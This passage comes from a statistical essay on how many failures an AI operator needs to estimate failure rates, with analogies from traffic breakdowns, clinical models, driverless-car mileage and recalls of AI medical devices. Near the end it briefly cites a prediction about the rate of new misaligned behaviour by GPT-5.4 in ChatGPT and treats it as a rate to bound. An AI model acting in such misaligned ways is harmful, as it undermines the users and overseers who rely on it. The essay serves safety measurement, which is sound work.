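where z is the distance, in standard deviations, between the load in question and the average load among the failures, both on the logarithmic scale. At the average, the curve is as precise as a constant rate. With 50 failures, the relative standard error is 14% there, 20% at one standard deviation away and 32% at two. The estimate is therefore weakest at unusually heavy loads, which may be where the operator most wants to know the risk.

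Comparing this with the simulation requires multiplying the theoretical standard error by about 0.8, which gives the average size of an error if errors are normally distributed, and then averaging over loads. The table weights each load by its expected number of failures, as Mikolasek did in 2020.

| Failures | Constant rate: relative standard error | Constant rate: 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate | Two-parameter curve: average error in theory | Two-parameter curve: Mikolasek's fitted line |
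|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | 0.74 to 1.32 | 15% | 16% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.81 to 1.22 | 11% | 11% |
| 200 | 7% | 0.87 to 1.15 | 8% | 6% |

Theory and simulation agree closely at 50 and 100 failures. This suggests that the errors have little to do with traffic, and that an AI operator who fits a two-parameter curve to that many failures should expect about the same precision.

At 200 breakdowns, the simulated error is lower than theory predicts. Part of the gap probably comes from fitting a straight line to a relationship that flattens out, since such a line tends to be too low at both ends. The line is also too low at 13 breakdowns, where it gives 26% and theory gives 30%.

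The artificial data may also have been less random than real traffic. In the 2020 paper, Mikolasek split the expected number of breakdowns at each flow into parts of about 0.5 and drew a yes or no for each part. A flow with two expected breakdowns therefore gets four coin tosses, and the total has a variance of 1. In real traffic, those two breakdowns would come from hundreds of records with a small risk each, and the variance would be close to 2. This method therefore understates the standard deviation by up to about 30%.

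It is unclear how much this affected the results. With 51.4 expected breakdowns, the rule should give totals with a standard deviation of about 5, compared with 7.2 for fully random breakdowns. The 2020 paper reports 7.1, close to the fully random figure. However, that figure describes the totals predicted by the fitted curves, not the breakdowns drawn, and 15 runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well. If the 2026 simulation used the same rule, the rule would have affected the largest datasets most, and correcting for it would raise the 6% error at 200 breakdowns to about 8%, in line with theory. It seems safer to plan with the theoretical figures.

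### Why uneventful records add so little precision

Neither formula contains the number of records, which is consistent with NIST's rule that precision depends on the number of failures. Fifty failures give a relative standard error of 14% whether they come from 5 million uses or 50 million. The extra uses without a failure lower the estimated rate but don't make it more precise in percentage terms.

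Wang tested this on simulated datasets with between 1,000 and 1 million records. As the datasets grew, the probability of an event fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 6,250, so the expected number of events rose only from 20 to 160. The mean squared error of the slope fell ninefold, close to the eightfold increase in events. It would have fallen about a thousandfold if precision depended on the number of records. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends the theory to models whose inputs need not have a linear effect. Mikolasek's 2020 simulation also found that a regression that included the number of breakdowns did not predict the error significantly better when the number of traffic records was added.

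This helps with a gap in the traffic evidence. The 2026 simulation covered breakdowns in about 1 in 140 to 1 in 1,200 records, but a serious AI failure might occur once in a million uses. The exact relative standard error of a failure share p, estimated from independent uses, is

√((1 − p)/d)

Reducing p from 1 in 140 to 1 in a million changes this by less than half a percent if d stays the same. Wang's proof likewise covers the case where the event rate approaches zero while the number of events grows. Rarity alone is therefore no reason to require more than 50 or 100 failures. But when failures are rarer, each one takes many more observations to collect, and false alarms become a greater problem, as the correction for detector errors showed.

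An operator also does not need every uneventful record to fit a load curve. In one of Wang's experiments, with 100,000 records and about 400 events, keeping a random tenth of the non-events gave almost the same precision as keeping them all. Keeping only as many non-events as events noticeably reduced precision. With 50 failures in 50 million uses, a random sample of 1 in 10,000 uneventful uses would leave about 5,000 uneventful records, or 100 for each failure. The analyst can fit an ordinary logistic regression to these records and all 50 failures, then add the logarithm of the sampling fraction, ln(1/10,000), to the intercept. Copying the failures to balance the data, another common practice, adds no information and can make the estimates less precise.

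The operator should still store the transcripts it leaves out of the analysis, in case it needs to reanalyze the log with a new definition of failure.

### From failures to exposure

If failures occur with probability p per use, the expected exposure needed to collect d of them is

N = d/p

| True failure rate | Exposure for 50 failures | For 100 | For 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 uses | 50,000 uses | 100,000 | 200,000 |
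| 1 in 100,000 uses | 5 million uses | 10 million | 20 million |
| 1 in 1 million uses | 50 million uses | 100 million | 200 million |
| 2 per 100 system-years | 2,500 system-years | 5,000 | 10,000 |

At one failure per million uses, 50 million uses produce 50 failures on average, but the count will fall below 50 almost half the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least 50 failures, the operator needs about 62 million uses.

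The thresholds are fairly easy to meet on a busy motorway. The Czech work zone had 52 breakdowns in 19 days without speed control, so 200 would have taken about ten weeks. The company in the invented log has eight failures in 400 system-years. At that rate, with all 1,000 copies in service, it would reach 50 failures in about two more years and 200 in about nine and a half.

Even that estimate is uncertain, because the formula requires the failure rate the company is trying to measure. With eight failures, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.9 to 3.9 per 100 system-years. The exposure needed for 50 failures could therefore be from about 1,300 to 5,800 system-years.

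Choosing a narrower denominator does not produce failures faster. In the earlier example of an assistant that answers questions about medicine doses, the failure rate was 1 in 5,000 dose questions, so 50 failures would take 250,000 such questions. But only 1 request in 500 was about doses, so the company would have to serve 125 million requests to receive that many. It could get 50 failures from fewer requests only by testing the system directly on dose questions.

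### Choosing a number for the decision

Medical statisticians have published thresholds much like Mikolasek's for a different task, checking whether an existing model predicts patients' risks correctly. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) used the records of more than 2 million British patients. They drew 10,000 samples for each number of events they tested, from 5 to 1,000. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more.

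They also found published studies with far fewer events. One study tested a model on data with a single event and reported a perfect score for ranking patients by risk, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00. An AI operator could make a similar mistake by checking a risk score against one incident that happened to have a high score.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept such rules as a starting point but argue that they can demand too much data in one setting and too little in another. They recommend first choosing how narrow the confidence interval must be and then calculating the sample size. For a constant failure rate, the calculation is simple. If the 95% interval should extend no further than a fraction w on either side of the estimate, the operator needs about

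d = (1.96/w)²

This gives 43 failures for ±30%, 96 for ±20% and 384 for ±10%. Mikolasek's 50 corresponds to about ±28%, which may be far more precision than a decision requires. Suppose a company will withdraw a system if it fails more than 5 times per million uses. Ten failures in 10 million uses give a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 per million, which is entirely below the limit. The company could therefore decide with a fifth of the traffic needed for 50 failures. If the limit were 1.2 per million, even 50 failures at the same rate would not be enough to decide.

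More complicated models need more failures. For a regression with m parameters fitted to d failures, the squared relative standard error, averaged over the failures, is about m/d. A two-parameter curve with 50 failures has a typical relative standard error of 20%. A model with ten features and an intercept would need about 275 failures to match that. Ren and colleagues' study of device recalls used more than 30 features and had 43 recalls. If they had fitted their model by ordinary maximum likelihood, this rough rule gives a typical relative standard error above 80%.

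In practice, the results can be worse than the rule suggests. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) reports simulations with 20 or 50 variables and, on average, between 2.5 and 10 events. With so few events, some combination of variables can separate the failures from the successes almost perfectly by chance. Ordinary maximum likelihood then tends to produce extreme estimates that predict new data badly. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, avoided many of these extremes, but an operator still can't use it to learn the separate effects of 20 variables from ten failures.

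### Comparing two systems

Operators often want to know whether a new version is safer, which can take more failures than estimating a single rate. Suppose the old and new versions have the same exposure, with d₁ and d₂ failures. The logarithm of the ratio of their rates has a standard error of about

√(1/d₁ + 1/d₂)

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. If the new version halves the failure rate, it should account for a third of all failures. About 74 failures are then needed, 49 from the old version and 25 from the new one. Testing instead whether the new version's share of failures is below one half requires 68. It is therefore reasonable to plan for 65 to 75 failures.

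| True reduction in the failure rate | Total failures for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 10 |
| 50% | 65 to 75 |
| 20% | about 640 |
| 10% | about 2,800 |

If the old version fails once in a million uses, detecting that the new version fails half as often takes nearly 50 million uses of each. Detecting a 10% reduction would take about 1.5 billion uses of each. Modest reductions in rare failures will therefore usually be impossible to confirm from deployment logs alone, even for heavily used products.

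The Czech work zone had 52 breakdowns in 7,447 records over 19 days without speed control. The operators then switched on variable speed limits, and the next dataset, which covers 20 days, has 39 breakdowns in 9,565 records. The breakdown rate fell from 0.70% to 0.41% of records, a reduction of 42%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 61%. The 91 breakdowns across both periods are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, but too few to distinguish a small benefit from a large one.

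For rates based on fewer than 100 deaths, Kochanek and colleagues describe checking whether the two 95% intervals overlap. Here, the intervals run from 0.52% to 0.92% without speed control and from 0.29% to 0.56% with it. They overlap slightly, so this common check would have missed the difference. Kochanek and colleagues warn that the check is conservative and that overlapping intervals do not rule out a significant difference. Calculating an interval for the ratio of the rates, as above, avoids the problem.

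The result also depends on the measure of exposure. The number of breakdowns per day fell by only 29%, with a 95% interval from a 53% reduction to an 8% increase. Speed control created more free-flow intervals, each of which could have led to another breakdown. The rate per record better measures how risky free-flowing traffic is, while the rate per day is closer to what drivers experience. Similarly, customers may use a better AI model more, so its failures per day may fall less than its failures per use.

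Neither rate allows for differences in flow. Mikolasek allowed for them by fitting a separate Weibull curve to each period, and estimated that speed control reduced the probability of a breakdown at the same flow by 40% to 50%. The curves' shape parameters were almost identical, at 6.75 and 6.86. Mikolasek suggests that engineers might fix the shape for similar roads and estimate only the scale, which would reduce the number of breakdowns needed, but cautions that nobody has properly tested this. An AI operator could likewise fix the shape across successive versions of a model if risk rose with load similarly in each.

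One reason to treat the trial cautiously is that the period with speed control had only 39 breakdowns. In the 2020 paper, Mikolasek advises against using fewer than about 50, and even with that many, errors can exceed 20%. The period also had unusually many breakdowns at around 65 cars in three minutes, which Mikolasek thinks could be due to chance, longer exposure to those flows, or queues spreading back from inside the roadworks. Mikolasek still considers chance very unlikely to explain the whole improvement, and the interval for the ratio of the rates supports this. But the two periods followed each other, so a change in the weather or in the drivers could have contributed. An AI company can avoid this weakness by randomly assigning requests to the old and new versions over the same period.

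### Conditions built into the simulation

Mikolasek drew the artificial capacities from a Weibull distribution and fitted a Weibull curve to them, so the simulation measured only the error due to chance. If the true curve has another form, collecting more failures makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the error caused by the wrong form. Mikolasek acknowledges that earlier support for the Weibull distribution in traffic relied on the faulty likelihood and may not hold under the corrected one. The choice of distribution matters even more for AI, because operators may want to know about risks far from most of their data, which is where the two curves fitted to METR's task data diverged.

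The artificial logs also had perfect labels and independent breakdowns. In a real AI log, some failures may be missing, and several recorded failures may come from a single fault. The 1/√d rule doesn't account for either problem.

The capacity distribution stayed the same throughout each dataset, but an AI system may change before it has produced enough failures. A service that is used a million times a day and fails once per million uses would produce about 50 failures in 50 days. If the company updates the model every 30 days, each version will produce only about 30 failures, and its estimated failure rate will have a relative standard error of 18%. Pooling several versions would bring the count above 50 but would give an average over all of them, including versions no longer in use.

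## When the log holds no failures or only a few

Few operators will record 50 serious failures from one version of a system, and many will record none. Suppose none of the 1,000 copies in the invented log had failed in their 400 system-years. The likelihood for a constant rate is then e^(−rT), which shrinks as r grows, so it is largest at r = 0. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore a failure rate of zero, the same as it would be after one afternoon without failures. The usual standard error, r/√d, is undefined because it becomes zero divided by zero.

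With no failures, a Weibull fit can estimate neither its time scale a nor its shape k. Each unfailed system contributes a factor of e^(−(c/a)^k) to the likelihood, where c is how long it has run. A very large a brings every such factor close to 1 whatever the value of k, so all shapes fit equally well. A single failure may not be enough to give an estimate, because if the failed system is also the oldest in the log, the likelihood keeps rising as k increases and never reaches a maximum.

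### Bounding the rate

An operator with a clean log can still rule out high failure rates. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean log would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−rT) = 0.05

r = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

If the log covers 400 system-years with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.75 per 100 system-years. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one failure in the log would have been more than 95%.

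With d failures, the bound is the rate at which d or fewer would have a 5% chance:

e^(−rT) × (1 + rT + (rT)²/2! + … + (rT)^d/d!) = 0.05

| Failures | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound | Bound as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00/T | none |
| 1 | 1/T | 4.74/T | 4.7 |
| 2 | 2/T | 6.30/T | 3.1 |
| 3 | 3/T | 7.75/T | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5/T | 10.51/T | 2.1 |
| 50 | 50/T | 63.3/T | 1.3 |

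The first failure raises the bound by more than half, and each of the next four adds about 1.4 to 1.6 to the numerator.

Published bounds can differ because some authors split the 5% chance of error between an upper and a lower limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses such two-sided limits for the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. For n clean samples, the upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. That is about 3.7/n at 95% confidence and 5.3/n at the 99% used in the paper's example. The lower limit stays at zero however many clean samples there are. A bound from a clean test applies only to the conditions of that test. In the same example, the model gave no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0, where a higher temperature makes the output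 more random.

The 3/T bound also applies only to failures that the operator would have noticed. If the detector catches a fraction Se of failures (its sensitivity), the bound on the true rate is 3/(Se × T). At 80% sensitivity, the bound is 3.75/T. At the 22% that Zhang and colleagues measured for their ordering agent, it is 13.6/T.

### Meeting a limit and measuring a rate

To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, an operator needs about 3 million uses without a failure, or 3/p for a limit of p. To measure a rate of one in a million, the operator needs at least 50 million uses, or 50/p for a rate of p, to reach Mikolasek's minimum of 50 failures. A run of 3/p uses without a failure is enough for many decisions, but the operator won't learn from it how far below the limit the true rate is.

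A system that only just meets the limit will usually fail this test. If its true rate is a third of the limit, it has a 37% chance of getting through 3/p uses without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. Allowing one failure and lengthening the test to 4.74/p uses raises that chance to 92%, without making the test more likely to accept a system whose rate exceeds the limit.

The operator has to choose between these tests in advance. Suppose it plans for 3/p uses without a failure, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4.74/p uses. A system exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

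Williams and colleagues set such a limit when they predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more. By the 3/p rule, ruling out a rate that high takes about 100,000 clean replies, assuming the audit can detect new kinds of misbehaviour.

### Extrapolating from three months to five years

The bound 3/T assumes a constant hazard, which a clean log cannot test. Suppose that 1,000 systems each run for three months without a failure. If the analyst fixes the shape k in advance, only the scale a is unknown, and the bound comes from

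e^(−1000 × (0.25/a)^k) = 0.05

with ages in years. This gives (0.25/a)^k = 0.003, so the three-month risk is at most 0.3% whatever the shape. Five years is 20 times as long, which makes the bound on the five-year risk

1 − e^(−0.003 × 20^k)

The second column of results below shows the same calculation for 250 systems that each run for a year, which is also 250 system-years of exposure.

| Weibull shape | Five-year risk: 1,000 systems for three months | Five-year risk: 250 systems for one year |
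|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (falling hazard) | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 2 (rising hazard) | 70% | 26% |

For the same failure-free log, the upper bound on five-year risk ranges from 1.3% to 70%, depending on the shape parameter the analyst assumes. Running fewer systems for longer narrows this range because it shortens the extrapolation. Running more systems for three months would lower every bound in the column but would not show which shape is right.

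It is hard to say which shapes are plausible for AI. A model does not wear out like a fuel pump, so a steep rise in its failure rate is less likely. But the rate could still rise as the model's medical knowledge goes out of date, the websites it uses change, and attackers learn its weaknesses. An operator should probably report the bound for several shapes, including at least one above 1, and avoid forecasts far beyond the age of the oldest system in the log.

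Traffic engineers have also fixed the shape so that they need data on fewer breakdowns. Brilon and colleagues found shapes between 9 and 15 in 2005 and suggested using 13. Mikolasek objects that this could badly distort the estimated risk at some flows. The Czech work zone provides an example. If an engineer fixes the shape at 13 when it is really 6.75, and the curve is correct at some central flow, the estimate is about three times the true risk at a flow 20% higher and about a quarter of the true risk at a flow 20% lower.

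Mikolasek put the objection more strongly in 2026, after simulating 15 logs with about 50 breakdowns each and a true shape of 7.5. The estimated shapes ran as high as 9.1, and Mikolasek concluded that fixing the shape looks "even less appropriate" because it stops the curve from adjusting to the data. The simulation does not fully support this conclusion, because all 15 logs had the same true shape and fixing it at 7.5 would have removed some of the error. It is better evidence against borrowing a shape from a single log, since an estimate based on 50 breakdowns can be wrong by a fifth.

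Mikolasek's alternative is to estimate the shape, which an operator with no failures cannot do. A wrong shape also leads to larger errors in the AI example, because the operator extrapolates to ages 20 times those observed, whereas the traffic engineer extrapolates to flows perhaps 20% above the usual ones.

### What a prior adds

A Bayesian analysis avoids an estimate of zero by combining the likelihood with a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst believed about the rate before seeing the log. The resulting posterior distribution gives the probability that the rate is below any chosen limit. The classical bound does not give this probability, because it describes only how often a test would produce a clean log.

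For K failures in N uses, a common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which gives an average rate of

(K + 1/2)/(N + 1)

The Jeffreys prior acts like half a failure in one extra use. A uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, acts like one failure in two extra uses and gives (K + 1)/(N + 2). The two estimates differ by about 1% after 50 failures, but with no failures the uniform prior's estimate is twice as high. The 95% upper bound with no failures is 3.00/N under the uniform prior and 1.92/N under the Jeffreys prior. With the same data, a prior equivalent to a tenth of a failure would lower the bound to about 0.6/N.

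Williams and colleagues used the Jeffreys formula when they compared predicted rates of misbehaviour with actual ones, because a category with no failures would otherwise have made the ratio infinite or undefined. This is a sensible fix for a ratio, but the half-failure that the formula adds to each category is not an observation. If an operator divided a log with no failures into 100 categories, applied the formula to each and added up the results, the total would include 50 failures that never happened.

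### The case against testing alone

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that some software needs. Butler and Finelli considered life-critical systems such as aircraft controls, where the requirement can be one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/T rule, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also rejected multiplying the small failure probabilities of several separately written programs, because showing that the programs fail independently would take a similar amount of testing.

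Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, a system that has run for T hours without failing has a probability of

T/(T + t)

of running for another t hours without failing. The chance of repeating its whole record is only one half. High confidence over a much longer period has to come from some other source, such as knowledge of how the engineers built the system.

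In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the argument to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. They estimated that the test fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive the distances required, and concluded that test-driving alone could not provide the evidence before the cars went on sale.

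One option is to count a more common event. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and air bags would still stop most crashes from becoming fatal. About 1 million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year. But driverless cars may have a different mix of crashes than human-driven cars, with a different share of them fatal.

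Heavy use of popular AI software also makes Butler and Finelli's arithmetic less discouraging than it was in 1993. A million copies running continuously would accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. These hours help provided that the copies keep running the same model and the operator can recognise a failure. But the operator gets this evidence after deployment, when a failure can already hurt someone.

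### Conservative Bayesian inference

The remaining option is to use evidence from before the test without overstating it. A full prior distribution assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, and few engineers could justify that much detail. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) instead uses two numbers, a target failure rate ε and the prior probability θ that the system already meets it. Of the infinitely many priors that fit these numbers, conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim under test.

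For a clean record and a limit p above the target, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. It gives the system no credit for perhaps being better than its target, and assumes that a system that misses the target also just misses the limit. After n clean miles, the odds that the system meets the limit are about

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. A developer who is 90% sure of meeting the target starts with odds of 9 to 1. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the failure-free miles only have to roughly double the starting odds.

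| Confidence before testing (θ) | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

With even odds at the start, the method needs almost the same distance as Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The last row shows how much the prior can matter, since a developer who is already 95% sure does not need to drive at all. The question is then what justifies that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. They accept that the problem of justifying beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars is still unsolved.

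A single death raises the mileage that Zhao and colleagues' theorem requires from 69 million to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million from the exact classical bound for one failure. The increase is so large because the worst prior now puts the developer's 90% at the lowest rate considered possible instead of at the target. A death would be almost impossible at that rate, so it counts heavily against the developer's theory. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one death in 10^15 miles. With a floor of one in 10^12, the requirement falls to about 0.9 billion miles. This dependence on the floor seems a serious drawback, because few people could defend one choice over the other.

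The method is more practical for modest requirements. Suppose an inspection robot has a limit of one failure in 1,000 miles and a target of one in 10,000. A developer who is already 90% sure the robot meets the target needs about 830 miles without a failure, while the classical bound requires about 3,000.

An operator can also spread the risk over time by starting with a small deployment and expanding it as the system operates without failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes such a scheme by Bishop and colleagues, called confidence bootstrapping. At each stage, conservative inference gives a lower bound on the chance of getting through a limited future period without a failure. Short periods help because that chance falls as the period gets longer. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has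 driven T miles without a failure has a 91% chance of driving another T/10 without one, but only a 50% chance of driving another T. The early stages still expose some people to a system with little evidence that it is safe.

### Ten years of driverless cars

Companies have now driven the 275 million miles that looked impossible in 2016. Waymo had completed 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and at its recent pace of more than 50 million miles a quarter, it would have passed 275 million about a week later. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected from human drivers on similar streets in five metropolitan areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

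| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo's 95% upper bound, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.76 | 3.77 |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.36 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.029 | 0.21 |

About 180 of the 183 injury crashes were therefore not serious. Three serious crashes are far too few to measure the rate well, since the relative standard error is 58%. But even the upper bound is less than a seventh of the human rate, so three are enough to tell whether Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

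A count this small is sensitive to definitions and delays. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists the severity as unknown until the report arrives. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report to NHTSA of a June 2026 crash in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, in which an SUV hit a stopped Waymo and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo's figures through March 2026 and through June both imply three serious crashes, including one in the Phoenix area, so the Scottsdale crash was probably not yet in the count. Adding it would raise the upper bound from 0.029 to 0.034 per million miles, still far below the human rate.

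More reports followed in July. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a Los Angeles crash in which a car hit a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. Another driver caused the pedestrian's serious injury, but the crash meets a definition that covers everyone hurt in a sequence of events involving a Waymo.

The evidence is much weaker for deaths. Waymo does not publish a separate count and acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Since the serious category includes deaths, its count implies at most three fatal crashes. If there were none, the upper bound would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human figure of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. The bound would be 1.75 with one fatal crash and 2.86 with three. The comparison is rough because the human figure counts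 deaths on all American roads, while Waymo counts its vehicles in crashes and excludes freeways. Waymo called its safety data "unequivocal" in September 2026, which is fair for injuries, but it is too early to say that about deaths.

Whether a death counts can also depend on the definition of failure. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a crash in Dallas in August, outside the five areas in Waymo's comparison. An assessor using conservative Bayesian inference with 90% prior confidence would need 69 million miles if such deaths did not count and about 1.6 billion miles if one did.

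Waymo's record also gives a partial test of Bishop's suggestion. Human drivers would have had 58 serious crashes among 1,024 with injuries, or 5.7%. Applying that share to Waymo's 183 injury crashes predicts about ten serious ones, but only three occurred. Counting the more common event would therefore have given a cautious overestimate, but only because Waymo's remaining crashes are milder. Waymo avoided 96% of the expected injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% of the expected rear-end injury crashes. The same method would underestimate catastrophic failures for an AI system that eliminated minor errors but kept the catastrophic ones.

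Crash counts miss some dangerous behaviour. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA began examining 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because Waymo's robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. Waymo had recalled its software for this fault in December 2025, and most of the reported incidents happened after the date it gave for completing the fix. Its recall filing reported no collisions, so a crash log would not have counted any of those passes as failures.

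## Shared faults and changing models

The school-bus fault was in Waymo's software, so a single defect could affect all 2,895 vehicles that NHTSA was examining. The standard errors and upper bounds in the previous sections assume that failures are independent. But copies of one AI model share their weights, and often their instructions, tools and safety filters. A bad update or a misconfiguration can make many copies fail together, and a log of such failures contains less information than a log of the same number of independent ones.

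### Counting independent failures

The effective number of failures is the number of independent failures that would give the same precision as the clustered failures observed. To calculate it, an analyst divides the log into groups, such as systems or weeks, and compares the variance of the failure counts with their mean. Independent failures at a constant rate have a variance equal to their mean. If the variance is φ times the mean, a total of d failures has a variance of about φd, and its relative standard error is

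√(φd) / d = 1/√(d/φ)

This is the earlier 1/√d rule with the failure count d replaced by the effective number of failures, d/φ, where φ is the variance-to-mean ratio. Waymo's 224 disengagements in California had a ratio of about 2, so they gave about as much information as 110 independent ones.

Suppose an investigation of the invented log finds that one fault caused five of the eight failures and that the other three were unrelated. For rare events, φ is close to the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total count, here (25 + 1 + 1 + 1)/8 = 3.5. The eight failures therefore provide about as much information as 2.3 independent failures, and the relative standard error rises from 35% to 66%. The effective number is lower than the number of separate causes, four, because the total depends heavily on the size of one cluster, and the same kind of fault might have affected two copies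 or fifty.

The analyst has to choose groups so that failures with a shared cause fall in the same group. Suppose 1,000 copies have 48 failures in 40 weeks, 20 of them in the week after a faulty update, and no copy fails twice. Each copy then has a count of 0 or 1, so φ across copies is about 0.95 and the failures look independent. Across weeks, with the other 28 failures scattered at random, φ is about 8, so the 48 failures carry about as much information as six independent ones. If the operator knows about the update, it can do better by estimating the background rate separately from the effect of bad updates. The 28 ordinary failures give the background rate with a relative standard error of 19%. But the log contains only one bad update, which is too few to estimate how often such updates happen or how many copies the next one will affect.

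### Repeat recalls

Recalls of AI medical devices are heavily clustered. In the data behind the recall survival curve, Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events on 60 of 950 devices. If the events had fallen on devices at random, about 166 devices would have had at least one. The recalled devices averaged 3.0 events each, with a standard deviation of 4.3.

The ratio φ has to include the 890 devices with no recalls. The squared counts add up to about 59 × 4.3² + 60 × 3.03², or 1,640. With a mean of 182/950 = 0.192 events per device, the variance is about 1.69, so

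φ = 1.69 / 0.192 = 8.8

effective number = 182 / 8.8 = 21

The recall rate therefore has a relative standard error of about 22%, compared with 7% if the events were independent. At the same ratio, matching Mikolasek's minimum of 50 breakdowns would take about 440 recall events.

This calculation assumes that every device had the same follow-up time. Follow-up times varied, but this cannot explain much of the clustering. Even if their standard deviation equaled their mean, independent recalls at this low rate would give a φ of only about 1.2.

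Part of the clustering comes from how the FDA numbers recalls. One issue can lead to several recall numbers, and Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as an event. A recall number that covers five devices therefore adds one event to each, and a comparison between devices does not treat those five events as a cluster. Grouping events by underlying issue or by manufacturer would account for this and might bring the effective number of events below 21.

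The effective number also depends on the quantity being estimated. An estimate of the share of devices ever recalled counts each recalled device once, and with 60 recalled devices its relative standard error is about 12%. It is more precise than the estimate of recalls per device, although it uses a third as many events.

Clustering weakens the study's comparison of early recalls. Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) happened within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices cleared through the same FDA route. If each device's recalls tend to come close together, the 95% interval for the 43% could be as wide as 22% to 65%. The lower end is close to the rate for all devices, so the excess of early recalls among AI devices might be much smaller than it looks.

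### How closely copies fail together

For N systems that each have the same small probability of failing, φ for the total count is about

1 + (N − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two systems. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this correlation by asking ten copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent ones. The market's accuracy was 67.6%, no better than the 70.2% of a single copy. Using 40 copies did not help, because the effective number cannot rise above 1/ρ however many copies there are. Between different model families the correlation was 0.40, so ten agents that all came from different families would be worth about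 2.2.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument that institutions sharing one model make perfectly correlated errors. Begin and colleagues' results suggest this claim is a little too strong for language models, whose output is partly random. The correlation between copies fell from 0.85 to 0.54 as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0.

These correlations are too high for a typical deployment log, because the copies all answered the same questions, while customers mostly ask different ones. But even a much lower correlation matters when there are many copies. With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.01, φ is about 11.

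Adding a second company's model as a backup helps less than it would if the two models failed independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so an operator who multiplies the two models' failure rates will tend to underestimate how often both fail on the same request.

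Dependence also weakens the evidence from a log with no failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe several reasons why software failures come in runs. The inputs may stay for a while in a range that the software handles badly, a first failure may corrupt the software's internal state, or conditions may become steadily harder. Their model includes the probability g that a use fails if the one before it failed. A run of failures then has an average length of 1/(1 − g), and a clean log is evidence only that few runs have started. After n clean uses, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about

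3 / (n(1 − g))

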